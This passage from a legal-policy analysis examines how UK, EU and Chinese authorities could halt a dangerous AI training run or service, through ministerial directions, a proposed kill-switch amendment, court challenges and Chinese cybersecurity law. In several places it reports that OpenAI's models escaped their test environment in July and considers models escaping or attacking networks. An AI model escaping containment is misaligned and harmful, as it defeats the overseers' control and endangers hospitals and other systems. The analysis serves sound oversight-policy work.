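An activity is essential if a minister considers it essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society. If banks and hospitals depended on a developer's models, ministers could probably name the developer itself. The amendments would also let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who decides investment-screening cases, issue directions.

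Both Houses must normally approve regulations naming new recipients before they take effect. In an urgent case, ministers could make them at once, but they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The 28 days would not include long recesses, and anything ministers had already done would remain valid.

For a vendor-related direction, the minister must consult the recipient and the supplier where practicable, but can skip consultation if it would harm national security. The minister can also withhold reasons and forbid the recipient to reveal the direction. The recipient gets a reasonable period to take any required action, but the amendments do not guarantee any period for things it must stop doing, so an order to stop could apply immediately.

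As introduced, the Bill set the maximum penalty for disobeying a direction at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to £100,000 a day. The EU AI Act caps the percentage at 3% for general-purpose models. Inspectors could check whether a company had obeyed, but Part 4 appears to contain no equivalent of the Dutch minister's power to have the required work done at the company's expense.

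### Whether a direction could stop a training run

In the earlier example, a half-trained model in London can break into well-defended computer networks. If its developer were using a commercial data centre, clause 43 would let ministers direct the data centre's operator only if the model threatened systems that the operator itself uses for essential work. A threat to hospitals or power stations elsewhere would not be enough.

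Ministers could argue that the model threatens the data centre it runs in. The government's definition of a compromise includes unauthorised access to a system and "anything which enables such access". A model that can break into well-defended networks might break into the data centre operator's network, and from there reach machines that serve banks or government departments. This argument would be strong if the model had already escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July, and reached the operator's controls.

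If ministers had only a test result as evidence, the operator could offer to isolate the developer's machines from its other customers. Isolation would remove most of the threat to the operator's systems and cost much less than a complete stop, so ministers would struggle to show that a complete stop was proportionate. Their case would be even weaker if the data centre held only the developer's chips, because stopping the run would protect no other customer there.

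A clause 43 direction could therefore probably stop a run after a security breach at the data centre, but it is doubtful that it could stop one before a breach. It could work in both case 1 and case 2, because the operator must obey it wherever the customer is based. In case 2, however, the run could resume abroad.

Vendor-related directions are less useful for stopping training, because the data centre supplies computing to the developer and does not use the developer's model. They would be better for protecting users. In case 3, where a foreign developer only sells access, ministers could order essential services to stop using a dangerous model without affecting anyone else's access.

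### Alex Sobel's amendment

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power specifically for AI emergencies in amendment NC12, titled *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. Its eleven other sponsors were from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, apart from one independent.

| Subsections | What they would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Allow regulations that give a minister power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy, in an emergency |
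| 2 | Define an emergency as a compromise of relevant computer systems, caused or worsened by a deployed AI system, that poses a catastrophic risk |
| 3 | Require a report to Parliament within seven days of an order, and reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House |
| 4 | Require data centres to install shutdown equipment and secure communications, hold regular exercises, and report and fix the causes before restarting |
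| 5–6 | Make it an offence to break those requirements, and let officials close premises or turn off systems if they suspect an offence |
| 7–8 | Require written reasons when officials do this, and let the High Court cancel or change the requirements or award compensation |
| 9–10 | Require guidance on how planning, licensing and other authorities can help data centres comply |
| 11–12 | Require a report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including "superintelligent AI" |

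A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the emergency existed. Parliament would debate the order but would not have to approve it, whereas emergency regulations do need its approval.

The preparations in subsection 4 could save more time than the shutdown power itself. An operator that had rehearsed a shutdown and had a secure line to the minister could probably carry out an order within minutes. Without that preparation, officials might spend hours finding the right person and proving the order was genuine.

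However, NC12 would not have covered a model still in training. An AI system would have counted as "used or deployed" only if it was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. The system must also have caused or contributed to the emergency. OpenAI's research prototype met neither condition in July, so an identical incident in a British data centre would probably have fallen outside the amendment. But once a released model had caused an emergency, ministers could have shut down a whole data centre, including any training runs inside it.

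The amendment let ministers shut down machines but did not expressly let them seize saved copies of model weights. Officials could take "any other action necessary" to control the risk, but only if they reasonably believed that an offence had occurred or was about to occur. So if an operator obeyed every requirement, its customer might still be able to move the weights abroad.

The Bill went to the Lords on 17 June without Sobel's clause. Adopting the clause would not have created the power immediately, because ministers would first have had to make the regulations, which the word "may" allowed but did not require them to do.

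### The proposals in the House of Lords

Peers revived the idea of a kill switch in early September, calling it a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, also proposed a clause giving the AI Security Institute powers to set standards, inspect companies and enforce the rules.

With these powers, the institute could have demanded access to models instead of negotiating for it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) that officials had worked with AI companies and the US government for several weeks to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. Inspections would also have made it easier to prove a danger during training.

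Clement-Jones also wanted companies to be able to appeal to a tribunal against penalties for disobeying a direction. The tribunal would have reconsidered the whole decision, and the company would not have had to pay while its appeal was pending. The direction itself would have stayed in force, so ministers could still have required an immediate stop. Another of his amendments required public consultation, normally for at least eight weeks, before ministers gave directions to a whole class of companies. It exempted national security directions to a specific company, so it would not have delayed an urgent order to one data centre.

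### The case for a shutdown power

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found in 2025 that the government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis. Ministers can already make emergency regulations, but they would have to draft them during the crisis. A dedicated power would let Parliament settle the conditions and safeguards in advance.

The NCSC's August guidance already advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown capability so that they can "pull the plug" if one of their own AI agents goes wrong, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. That advice assumes the operator wants to stop the agent, so a state power would matter when the operator refuses, cannot act, or does not recognise the danger.

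Closing a large data centre might disable hospitals and payment systems along with the dangerous model. Even if the government never used the power, an attacker who gained control of the shutdown equipment could cause the same damage deliberately. NC12 addressed some of these risks by requiring secure communications and exercises. A narrower power to disconnect particular machines would reduce the damage further, but officials would need to know which machines were running the model.

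### The government's refusal

On 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected the proposal, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available, or if companies developed them, elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, summarising a BBC report). *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes a blunter version, that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

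This is a good argument in case 3, because no order to a British data centre can stop a model that runs in the United States. It is weaker in case 2, because moving a run abroad takes time. A delay of a few weeks might give people enough time to repair vulnerable systems or persuade another government to act.

The argument barely applies to case 1, for example if Google DeepMind trained a dangerous model on machines in London. Stopping that model would still be worthwhile because it posed the immediate danger, even if another developer eventually built something similar. Governments close unsafe factories for the same reason, even though other countries have factories too.

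A domestic shutdown could also limit harm from a foreign model. If copies of it were attacking hospitals from servers in Britain, switching off those servers would stop that part of the attack. Copies on servers abroad might continue, so ministers would also need international help, but that is a weak reason to leave the British servers running.

Another criticism is that the proposal does nothing about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026) reported the view that British firms also need to reduce that dependence. If essential services all relied on one American model, ministers might hesitate to block it even if they had the power. A tested replacement would make a shutdown power easier to use, but building that replacement could take years.

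Other reports in September suggested that ministers were exploring a power to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. This would not necessarily contradict the refusal, since limiting who can use a model is a smaller step than shutting down a data centre. But Narayan's statement of 12 October, which set out the government's next steps on AI security, did not include such a power. Narayan promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, including ways to "contain the risks", but did not explain what ministers would do if a company refused to help.

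On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). An international agreement would address the government's objection about development abroad, but each country would still need a domestic power to enforce it.

### The clause on losing control of AI agents

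The government made one concession to those worried about AI. On 19 October it tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The new clause, which the Lords agreed on 26 October, lets ministers make regulations about incidents in which people lose oversight or control of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human help).

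The clause is unusual in which companies it can bind. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as covering AI companies anywhere in the world and giving the government very broad discretion to inspect them and test their systems. On this reading, the UK government could question an American developer about an incident in California, although it would struggle to enforce its demands if the company had no staff or customers in the UK.

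Such a power would have suited the July incident better than NC12, because developers can lose control of an agent whether or not the public can use it. Investigators could ask what the model had done, which safeguards had failed and whether similar models were still running. If the regulations also cover near misses, which Narayan said the government was considering, officials might learn of a problem before it harmed any outside company.

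The clause allows the government to make regulations on investigating incidents and compelling companies to cooperate, but it gives ministers no immediate power to stop anything. The government has promised to consult industry before making the regulations, which will determine what investigators can do. Investigators might, for example, be able to require a company to preserve a model and its records. That could mean pausing further training on that copy, but the company could save it and continue with another.

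Ministers might try to write a broader duty into the regulations, such as requiring a company to suspend an agent until it had fixed the cause of an incident. That would come closer to a halt order, and ministers could justify it as preventing a recurrence. A temporary suspension of one agent would be easier to defend than a ban on training, because British courts usually expect clear words in an Act before they let ministers use regulations to close down a lawful business. A company could argue that Parliament had given ministers only a power to investigate failures, and that the government had publicly rejected a power to shut AI down.

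## Court challenges to a halt in the EU and the UK

A developer in the EU or the UK can ask a court to suspend a halt order at once and, later, to rule that it was unlawful. China offers no comparable review. Suspension, called interim relief, matters most in an emergency, because a halt of a few weeks will probably end before any court decides whether it was lawful. The table gives the timing of four cases that resemble a halt, though none involved AI.

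| Case | What the authority did | Measure adopted | Ruling on lawfulness | Time between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pfizer* | The EU banned an antibiotic in animal feed | 17 December 1998 | 11 September 2002 | 45 months | Upheld |
| *Bank Mellat* | The UK cut an Iranian bank off from its financial sector | 9 October 2009 | 19 June 2013 | 44 months | Struck down |
| *RT France* | The EU banned a Russian-funded broadcaster | 1 March 2022 | 27 July 2022 | 5 months | Upheld |
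| *LetterOne* | The UK forced an investment firm to sell a broadband company | 19 December 2022 | 21 November 2024 | 23 months | Upheld |

The fastest of these rulings took 148 days, even though the judges had given the case priority. That is slightly longer than the 145-day training run in the earlier example.

### Asking for a suspension

A developer halted by an EU institution would apply to the General Court, which hears companies' challenges to EU measures. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, suing the institution does not suspend its measure, but the court can suspend it on request. In a very urgent case, the court's president can grant a suspension before hearing the other side. Article 279 lets the court order other interim measures, such as allowing a training run to continue under supervision.

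The developer must meet two conditions (Cabrera Blázquez, 2022, *European Court of Justice rejects RT France's urgent application for lifting of the EU's sanctions*). It needs a prima facie case, meaning legal arguments that look serious on first examination. It must also show urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final ruling. The president can then weigh the developer's interests against the public's.

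The first condition should not be too hard to meet, since so much of the law on halting AI is untested. Urgency is much harder to show, because the court normally assumes that money can make up for a financial loss. RT France applied for a suspension on 8 March 2022 and was refused on 30 March, having given the court no figures for its losses.

In 1999, the drug company Pfizer failed for similar reasons to get an EU ban on virginiamycin suspended. Pfizer was the only producer of this antibiotic, which farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999), as the General Court was then called, said he would suspend the ban only if it could endanger the company's existence or irreparably damage its market share. Pfizer could still sell the drug outside the EU, and it had not shown that its Belgian factory would close. The ban was also due for review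 by the end of 2000.

A large American developer would have the same difficulty if the Commission ordered it to withdraw a model, because it could keep selling the model elsewhere. Mistral would have a better chance against an order that stopped its main training run. It would have to prepare detailed accounts within days, showing that it might run out of money or lose customers for good.

In England, a judge first asks whether there is a serious issue to be tried, then weighs the harm of suspending the order against the harm of leaving it in place. A duty judge can hear an urgent application within hours. English courts don't normally award damages just because a government decision was unlawful, so the developer can argue that it would never recover its losses, which gives it an advantage over a company in the EU courts. But judges give great weight to ministers' views on national security,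 as the High Court did when it refused to suspend an order requiring the Chinese-backed majority owner of Future Technology Devices International to sell its stake. The judge can also make a company promise to cover any losses the suspension causes, but that promise would be of little use if the danger is an attack on hospitals or power grids.

Developers can challenge member states' orders in national courts. In France, an urgent-applications judge can rule within 48 hours when a measure infringes a fundamental freedom in a serious and plainly unlawful way. In Germany, an objection normally suspends an administrative order automatically, so officials would have to order immediate enforcement and explain why in writing. If they did not order it, the developer could legally keep training while its objection was pending.

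### Whether the authority had the power

The developer's best argument would often be that no law allowed the halt. Judges tend to defer to officials about how dangerous something is, but they decide for themselves what a statute means. In a UK court, the developer could argue that renting chips does not let ministers use the National Security and Investment Act to stop training. In an EU court, it could argue that the AI Act does not cover a model nobody has supplied. Neither argument would require it to show that the model was safe.

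Companies can normally challenge only acts with binding legal effects. A request under Article 93 of the AI Act would probably count as binding, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it, though the Commission might argue otherwise to avoid a challenge. The EU courts can also cancel, reduce or increase such a fine.

RT France made a similar argument about powers. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and on 1 March the Council banned several Russian-controlled channels from broadcasting in the EU. RT France, a French company funded almost entirely by the Russian state, argued that only the French media regulator could punish it for what it broadcast. The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument in *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022). It held that the EU could use its foreign-policy powers even though national regulators had powers of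 their own, and that separate national bans could not have been as uniform or as immediate as an EU ban.

Three Dutch internet providers that had to apply the bans also sued and lost in March 2025 (Munch, 2025, *ECJ dismisses claims that Council decisions and regulations targeting Russian outlets violate internet providers' rights*). The EU could therefore probably direct a sanctions order at data centres as well as the developer. These rulings are much less useful for a halt on ordinary safety grounds, where there is no foreign aggressor and the Council cannot rely on its foreign-policy powers.

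In Britain, a developer cannot defeat an Act of Parliament by arguing that it exceeds legal powers. Judges can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. But they can quash emergency regulations, so a developer has more to gain from suing over those than over a statute passed in a day, like the one for British Steel.

### Whether the developer had a hearing

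In October 2009 the UK Treasury ordered everyone in the financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The order took effect three days later, according to UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it was unfair to give the bank no warning. The Treasury should have let the bank respond first, unless that was impractical or would have defeated the purpose of the order. Giving it that chance would not have defeated the purpose, because the bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the order as before it.

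The Treasury argued that it had made the order through a statutory instrument, secondary legislation that Parliament had to approve. The majority replied that this made no difference when the measure targeted an identifiable company. A developer could make the same argument against emergency regulations that named its model.

A government has a better reason not to warn an AI developer, since the company could copy its weights abroad within hours of a warning. But that justifies acting without a hearing only for the first few days. Ministers could freeze the weights and pause the training run without notice, hear the company within 72 hours and then decide whether to continue. If the developer was already sharing test results with the government and had agreed not to move anything, even the initial freeze and pause would be hard to defend without a hearing.

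The EU judges were more lenient in *RT France*. They held that the Council could skip the hearing because of the "extreme urgency" at the start of a war, when any delay might have made the ban ineffective. They added that a hearing could not have changed the outcome, since the evidence was what RT France had already broadcast. That second reason would seldom apply to AI, because the developer usually knows more about its model than officials do and could explain that a test was faulty or that it had already fixed the problem.

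### Whether the evidence was good enough

*Pfizer* is the closest precedent for a halt based on a contested forecast. Scientists knew that bacteria in animals could become resistant to the antibiotic virginiamycin. They did not know how often this resistance passed to people, which could make related human medicines useless. The Council banned the drug across the EU even though the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that it posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

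The judges upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before they are certain how serious a risk is. The German Law Journal's *Precautionary Principle* explains that conclusive proof was unnecessary, but a purely hypothetical risk was not enough. The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), likewise states that authorities may not act on mere conjecture. The Council could reject the committee's conclusion if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

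On that standard, a survey in which researchers estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence for stopping a particular run. Tests showing that the model could break into well-defended networks would be much stronger. Like the evidence of resistance in animals, they would establish the dangerous property and leave only the likelihood of harm uncertain. Records of similar models escaping, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would help show how likely harm was. The EU courts have mostly applied the precautionary principle to health and the environment, so a developer might dispute that it covers cyber-attacks. But the AI Act is partly meant to protect health and safety, and attacks on hospitals would threaten both.

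English judges reach a similar result by deferring to ministers. LetterOne, an investment firm founded by Russian businessmen, bought the broadband company Upp in January 2021. After two of the founders came under sanctions, ministers ordered LetterOne to sell Upp on national security grounds. LetterOne sold it to Virgin Media O2 in 2023 and challenged the order in court, arguing that the process had been unfair and that milder safeguards would have worked. The High Court rejected the challenge. The government's case was about what the owners might do, or be pressured to do, in future, so the ruling supports government action based on a predicted risk. It would give less support to a halt if independent experts had tested the AI model and disagreed with the government, because LetterOne had no comparable test results to offer.

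Some of the evidence may be secret. In *Bank Mellat*, the High Court agreed to consider material that the bank and its lawyers could not see, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013). A security-cleared advocate can now challenge such material on a company's behalf, but generally cannot discuss it with the company. This would seriously handicap a developer in an AI case, because its engineers might be the only people able to spot a mistake in a test. The government could reduce the problem by giving the engineers a technical summary that left out its intelligence sources.

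### Whether the halt was proportionate

Judges in both systems ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. In *Bank Mellat*, the Treasury's measure failed the first test. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court found that the Treasury had no rational reason to single out this bank, because other banks posed the same kind of risk. The majority also objected that the Treasury's reasons in court differed from those ministers had given Parliament. The four dissenting judges thought the Treasury had good reasons for not acting against the other banks.

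An AI developer could use the majority's reasoning if its rivals had similar models. Anthropic made a similar point in June, when it found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. Ministers would need to explain from the start why they had stopped this developer, for instance because its model was more capable or its security was worse. A British developer could also quote the government's argument against a shutdown power, that blocking models only in Britain achieves little. Ministers would then have to explain why this halt was different.

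In *RT France*, the EU judges considered milder measures such as warning banners, bans on particular programmes and a ban in only some countries. They concluded that these would be ineffective, or impractical for a rolling news channel. A court reviewing a halt to a training run would probably ask whether officials had considered cutting the machines off from the internet, excluding data about hacking from the next stage of training, or placing inspectors in the data centre. Officials who had not would struggle to defend the halt.

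The developer's rights affect how strong the justification for a halt must be. EU institutions must respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and so must member states when they apply EU law. The Charter no longer applies in the UK, where companies rely on the European Convention on Human Rights.

| Right | EU Charter | European Convention | How useful against a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Article 17 | Article 1 of Protocol 1 | Strong if officials destroy weights, weaker for a pause |
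| Running a business | Article 16 | No separate right | Easy to invoke, but authorities can often justify limits |
| Expression and information | Article 11 | Article 10 | Stronger for a public chatbot than for a training run |
| Scientific research | Article 13 | Partly covered by Article 10 | Strongest for a university or a research lab |

Article 52 of the Charter allows limits on these rights if they have a legal basis, leave the essence of the right intact, serve a recognised public aim and are proportionate. RT France lost its claims on both freedom of expression and freedom to conduct a business. The judges stressed that the ban was temporary, that the company could still make programmes and sell them outside the EU, and that it had not proved it was about to go bankrupt. They also noted that its owner was funded from the Russian state budget. Similar reasoning about a parent company's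 resources could count against a subsidiary of Alphabet.

In *Freedom of information and the European Union's competences* (2026), Mastroianni, the judge who prepared the case for the court, warns against reading too much into the ruling and says that an ongoing armed conflict "obviously influenced" the outcome. An AI developer could argue that judges should examine a peacetime halt more strictly, although a pause in training restricts expression less than a ban on a news channel does.

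Courts have paid less attention to the right to scientific research. In 2020 the Court of Justice relied partly on academic freedom when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest. A commercial developer could argue that training a model is also research, but it would still have to respond to the evidence of danger.

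### Suspending rights in an emergency

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state depart from some rights, including property and expression, during a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state must notify the Council of Europe of this departure, called a derogation, which may go only as far as the emergency strictly requires.

A government would rarely need to derogate to stop a training run, because the rights to property and expression already allow proportionate limits. Britain imposed its COVID-19 lockdowns without derogating. Derogating would not guarantee success in court either. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Britain derogated to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted in 2004 that there was an emergency but still ruled against the detentions, partly because they applied only to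 foreigners. The EU Charter has no equivalent of Article 15, so an EU halt would always have to meet the ordinary test in Article 52.

### When the state must pay

A state that takes property permanently must normally pay compensation reasonably related to its value, but it does not always have to pay for restricting how the property is used. A 30-day pause would probably count as a restriction, while deleting the weights would look much more like a taking. The Convention does not generally protect profits that a company only hopes to make, so the developer could struggle to claim compensation for a delayed release. Some national laws are more generous, including the Dutch act used against Nexperia.

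If an EU halt is unlawful, the developer can sue for damages. According to case summaries on the legal database Lexploria, it must show that the EU broke a rule meant to protect parties like it, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that the breach directly caused the loss. Where an institution has wide discretion, a serious breach means that the institution "manifestly and gravely disregarded" the limits of that discretion. According to Lexploria's summary of a 2010 ruling on the drug company Artegodan, the courts use this strict test partly so that fear of paying damages does not stop institutions from acting in the public interest. The court refused Artegodan damages even though the Commission decision that took its slimming drug off the market had already been annulled.

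The EU rule on interim relief is rather harsh, because the courts refuse to suspend a measure if money can repair the loss, but often refuse to award damages later. A developer could therefore win its case after two years and receive nothing for the lost time.

British ministers face more financial risk if they breach Convention rights, because the Human Rights Act allows courts to award damages for such breaches. After its victory, Bank Mellat sued the Treasury for more than £1 billion, and the two sides settled in 2019.

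### Arguing over a contested forecast

Suppose ministers have the legal power to pause the London training run described earlier, in which a half-trained model has shown that it can break into well-defended networks. They order a 30-day pause, and the developer asks a judge to suspend the order.

The developer says that the model has not attacked anyone and that experts disagree about whether it ever would. Leaving its 100,000 chips idle for the 30-day pause costs $144 million, at $2 an hour per chip. Rivals gain a month, and customers waiting for the new model may sign contracts with them.

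Ministers answer that the developer can resume from its last saved copy, so it loses time and money but not the model. But if the model escapes or someone steals the weights, no court can get every copy back. The ministers want the 30 days to repeat the tests and check the developer's security.

A simple calculation supports the ministers. If an escape would cause $100 billion of damage, the pause is worth its $144 million cost if it has more than a 0.144% chance (about 1 in 700) of preventing that damage. The same calculation would justify stopping almost anything if officials could name a large enough disaster, but under *Pfizer*, officials must first show, with scientific support, that the danger is more than a guess. The calculation also depends on the chance that this particular pause prevents the harm, which may be close to zero if a rival is about to release an equally capable model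 with no safeguards.

On these facts, a judge would probably leave the pause in place, because the test results concern this model, the order is short, and the possible harm to the public is much harder to undo than the harm to the company. The developer's chances would improve if it offered to disconnect the machines from the internet and let inspectors watch the run. Its chances would improve further if ministers asked for another 30 days without having finished the tests.

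How officials write the order can make it considerably easier to defend.

| What the order should contain | Why it would help in court |
|---|---|
| Dated test results from this model, with the methods used | Gives the forecast the scientific support that *Pfizer* requires |
| Reasons for stopping this developer and not its rivals | The lack of a good reason sank the order in *Bank Mellat* |
| Milder measures considered, and why each would fail | Answers the second question on proportionality |
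| A hearing within 72 hours if there was none beforehand | Limits the unfairness of acting by surprise |
| A fixed end date, with the time tied to specific tests | Shows that the pause is no longer than officials need |
| Early release if independent evaluators find the model safe enough | Ends the order when the danger does |
| Renewal only on fresh evidence | Stops a short pause from becoming a permanent ban |
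| Saved weights sealed, not deleted | Keeps the halt reversible and any compensation lower |

The renewal clause needs particular care, because a developer's lawyers could argue that an end date means little unless officials have to prove their case again when it arrives. They could cite the EU's ban on RT France. It was due to expire on 31 July 2022, and the judges relied on that date when they called it temporary, but the EU has kept renewing the ban on RT channels. *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today applies also to free websites* (2026), issued by the Court of Justice of the European Union more than four years after the ban began, treats it as still in force.

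## Chinese law on stopping an AI service or project

China had no national law specifically on AI in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). But officials can stop a public chatbot fairly easily, because its provider must register it before launch. To stop a training run, they would have to use cybersecurity, data or emergency laws written for other dangers. The conditions for using those laws are loose, and a company would have little chance of persuading a court to suspend an order from the central government.

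### Who can act

| Authority | Main role | What it could do to an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| State Council (the central government) | Leads the response to the most serious emergencies | Set up a national command, or restrict network communications in a region |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Registers public AI services and coordinates cybersecurity | Withhold registration, order changes or start a security review |
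| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Licenses telecoms and data-centre companies | Suspend a data-centre operator's licence for breaking the rules |
| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police | Investigate intrusions, detain people and seize equipment as evidence |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles espionage and other threats to the state | Investigate a developer and demand technical help |
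| Local governments | Respond first to emergencies in their area | Close premises or requisition equipment |

Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law makes the CAC responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The CAC would therefore probably lead in most AI cases, unless the danger became a general emergency. The Communist Party can also give instructions through its own channels.

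### Registration before a public service opens

The main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other authorities issued in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 17 requires registration and a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Almost any general-purpose chatbot could do that.

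Under a national standard published in April 2025, a provider must first document that it trained the model on acceptable data, followed the rules for labelling that data and has a plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks, which concern illegal content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct, individual rights and reliability. The tests mainly cover what a chatbot tells its users, so a model that was very good at hacking could pass.

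Once the service is open, the authorities can order the provider to correct a fault. If the provider refuses, or the breach is serious, they can suspend the service under Article 21 of the measures. Under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, if a company fails to remove banned content, officials can suspend its business, close its websites or apps, and revoke its licences.

A formal suspension can take a few weeks. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a company facing closure has five working days to request a hearing, and officials must give at least seven working days' notice of the hearing. But an order to correct a fault needs no hearing because it is not a penalty, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can demand a change the same day. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked in China.

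Chinese officials can keep a domestic chatbot from launching by withholding registration. The developer could still use the model internally or, like many Chinese companies, publish its weights. The EU has no comparable approval stage for general-purpose models.

### What the 2023 measures leave out

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer could therefore train a frontier model and use it internally for years without registering it.

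The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for research before release, but the two sets of rules differ in other ways.

| Situation | China's 2023 measures | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model before release | Not covered | Mostly not covered, but very large runs may require notice to the Commission |
| Using a model only inside the company | Excluded | Disputed |
| Selling access only to customers abroad | Not covered | Generally not covered |
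| Opening a chatbot to the public | Registration and tests first | No prior approval for the model |

The Chinese measures exclude internal use more clearly, because they expressly leave out companies that use the technology themselves. China also has no equivalent of the EU's 10²⁵-operation threshold, so officials get no automatic warning of a large training run under the measures. Article 7 regulates training data, but it applies to providers, and a company that offers no public service can argue that it is not a provider.

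### Cybersecurity and data laws that could reach training

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is halfway through training a model that can already break into well-defended networks. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and the company refuses to stop training it.

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20, the law's first provision on AI, mostly commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing. It also calls for stronger risk monitoring and security supervision, but it gives no one the power to stop a model.

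Some of the law's general articles are more useful. The law defines a network as a system of computers that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information, which easily covers a cluster of training chips. Under Article 58, provincial or central authorities can summon the operator's managers if the network poses "relatively significant security risks", and the operator must make the changes they require. Officials could argue that a cluster poses such a risk if it holds a model that could escape. The developer could answer that its cluster is secure and that the law protects networks from attack and does not limit what software can do.

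After an incident, Article 57 lets officials require "technical measures and other necessary measures" to stop the harm from spreading. If the model had escaped its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July, this wording would probably support an order to switch it off. Under Article 60, the State Council can also restrict network communications in a particular area, which might contain an escape but would not stop the training.

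The fines are small for a large AI developer. A company that neglects its security duties can be fined at most 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, even if it causes exceptionally serious damage. A developer renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would spend that much in a little over seven hours. Police can also detain people who hack into networks or supply tools "specifically used" for hacking, usually for no more than 15 days if the conduct is not a crime. A general-purpose model is not made specifically for hacking, so this rule would be hard to apply to a training run.

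The Data Security Law of 2021 may give officials a better way to pause a training run. It covers the storage, use and processing of data, and a training run involves all three. Article 24 provides for a national security review of data processing that affects or may affect national security. Under review rules that took effect in 2022, the CAC can examine online platform operators whose data processing raises such concerns. During the review, the company must take the steps officials require to prevent or reduce the risk, which could include pausing a run.

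The CAC used an earlier version of the review rules against Didi, a ride-hailing company, in 2021. It announced a review on 2 July, two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and barred the company from registering new users. On 4 July it told app stores to remove the app. The app did not return until January 2023, after the CAC had fined Didi about 8 billion yuan, mostly for mishandling personal data. The service kept running throughout for existing users, who could still book rides.

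A company that trains Alibaba's or ByteDance's models would probably count as a platform operator, because both groups run large online services. A laboratory that offers no service to the public could argue that the review rules do not apply to it. The CAC would then need another legal basis, but it could first ask the laboratory to pause while lawyers looked for one.

### National security and export law

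The National Security Law of 2015 has the broadest wording. Article 59 provides for reviews of key technologies, network products and "other major matters and activities" that may affect national security. A frontier training run could easily qualify. But the law mainly states principles and has no detailed procedure for reviewing AI development, so officials would normally combine it with a more specific law, as the CAC did with Didi.

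The same law lets central departments and local governments take control measures after a major event that endangers national security. In a formal state of emergency, the authorities can restrict the rights of citizens and companies. A test result alone would hardly justify declaring a state of emergency, but a model attacking power grids might.

Export controls could keep a model in China, but they would not stop a developer from training it. The Export Control Law covers technology as well as goods, and it lets the government impose temporary controls on items not yet on its control list, for up to two years at a time. In August 2020, while the US government was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China restricted exports of the kind of recommendation technology the app uses. A similar restriction could stop a developer from sending model weights abroad, and might also stop it from publishing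 them, since people in other countries could download them.

None of these laws gives the Chinese government much control over a foreign developer. The 2025 amendment expanded the Cybersecurity Law's reach abroad (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). Under Article 77, the police ministry can freeze the assets of foreign organisations that seriously damage China's cybersecurity, but this would have little effect on a company with no assets in China. A Chinese developer that rents chips in South-East Asia is easier to control, because officials can give orders to its managers in China.

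### The emergency system

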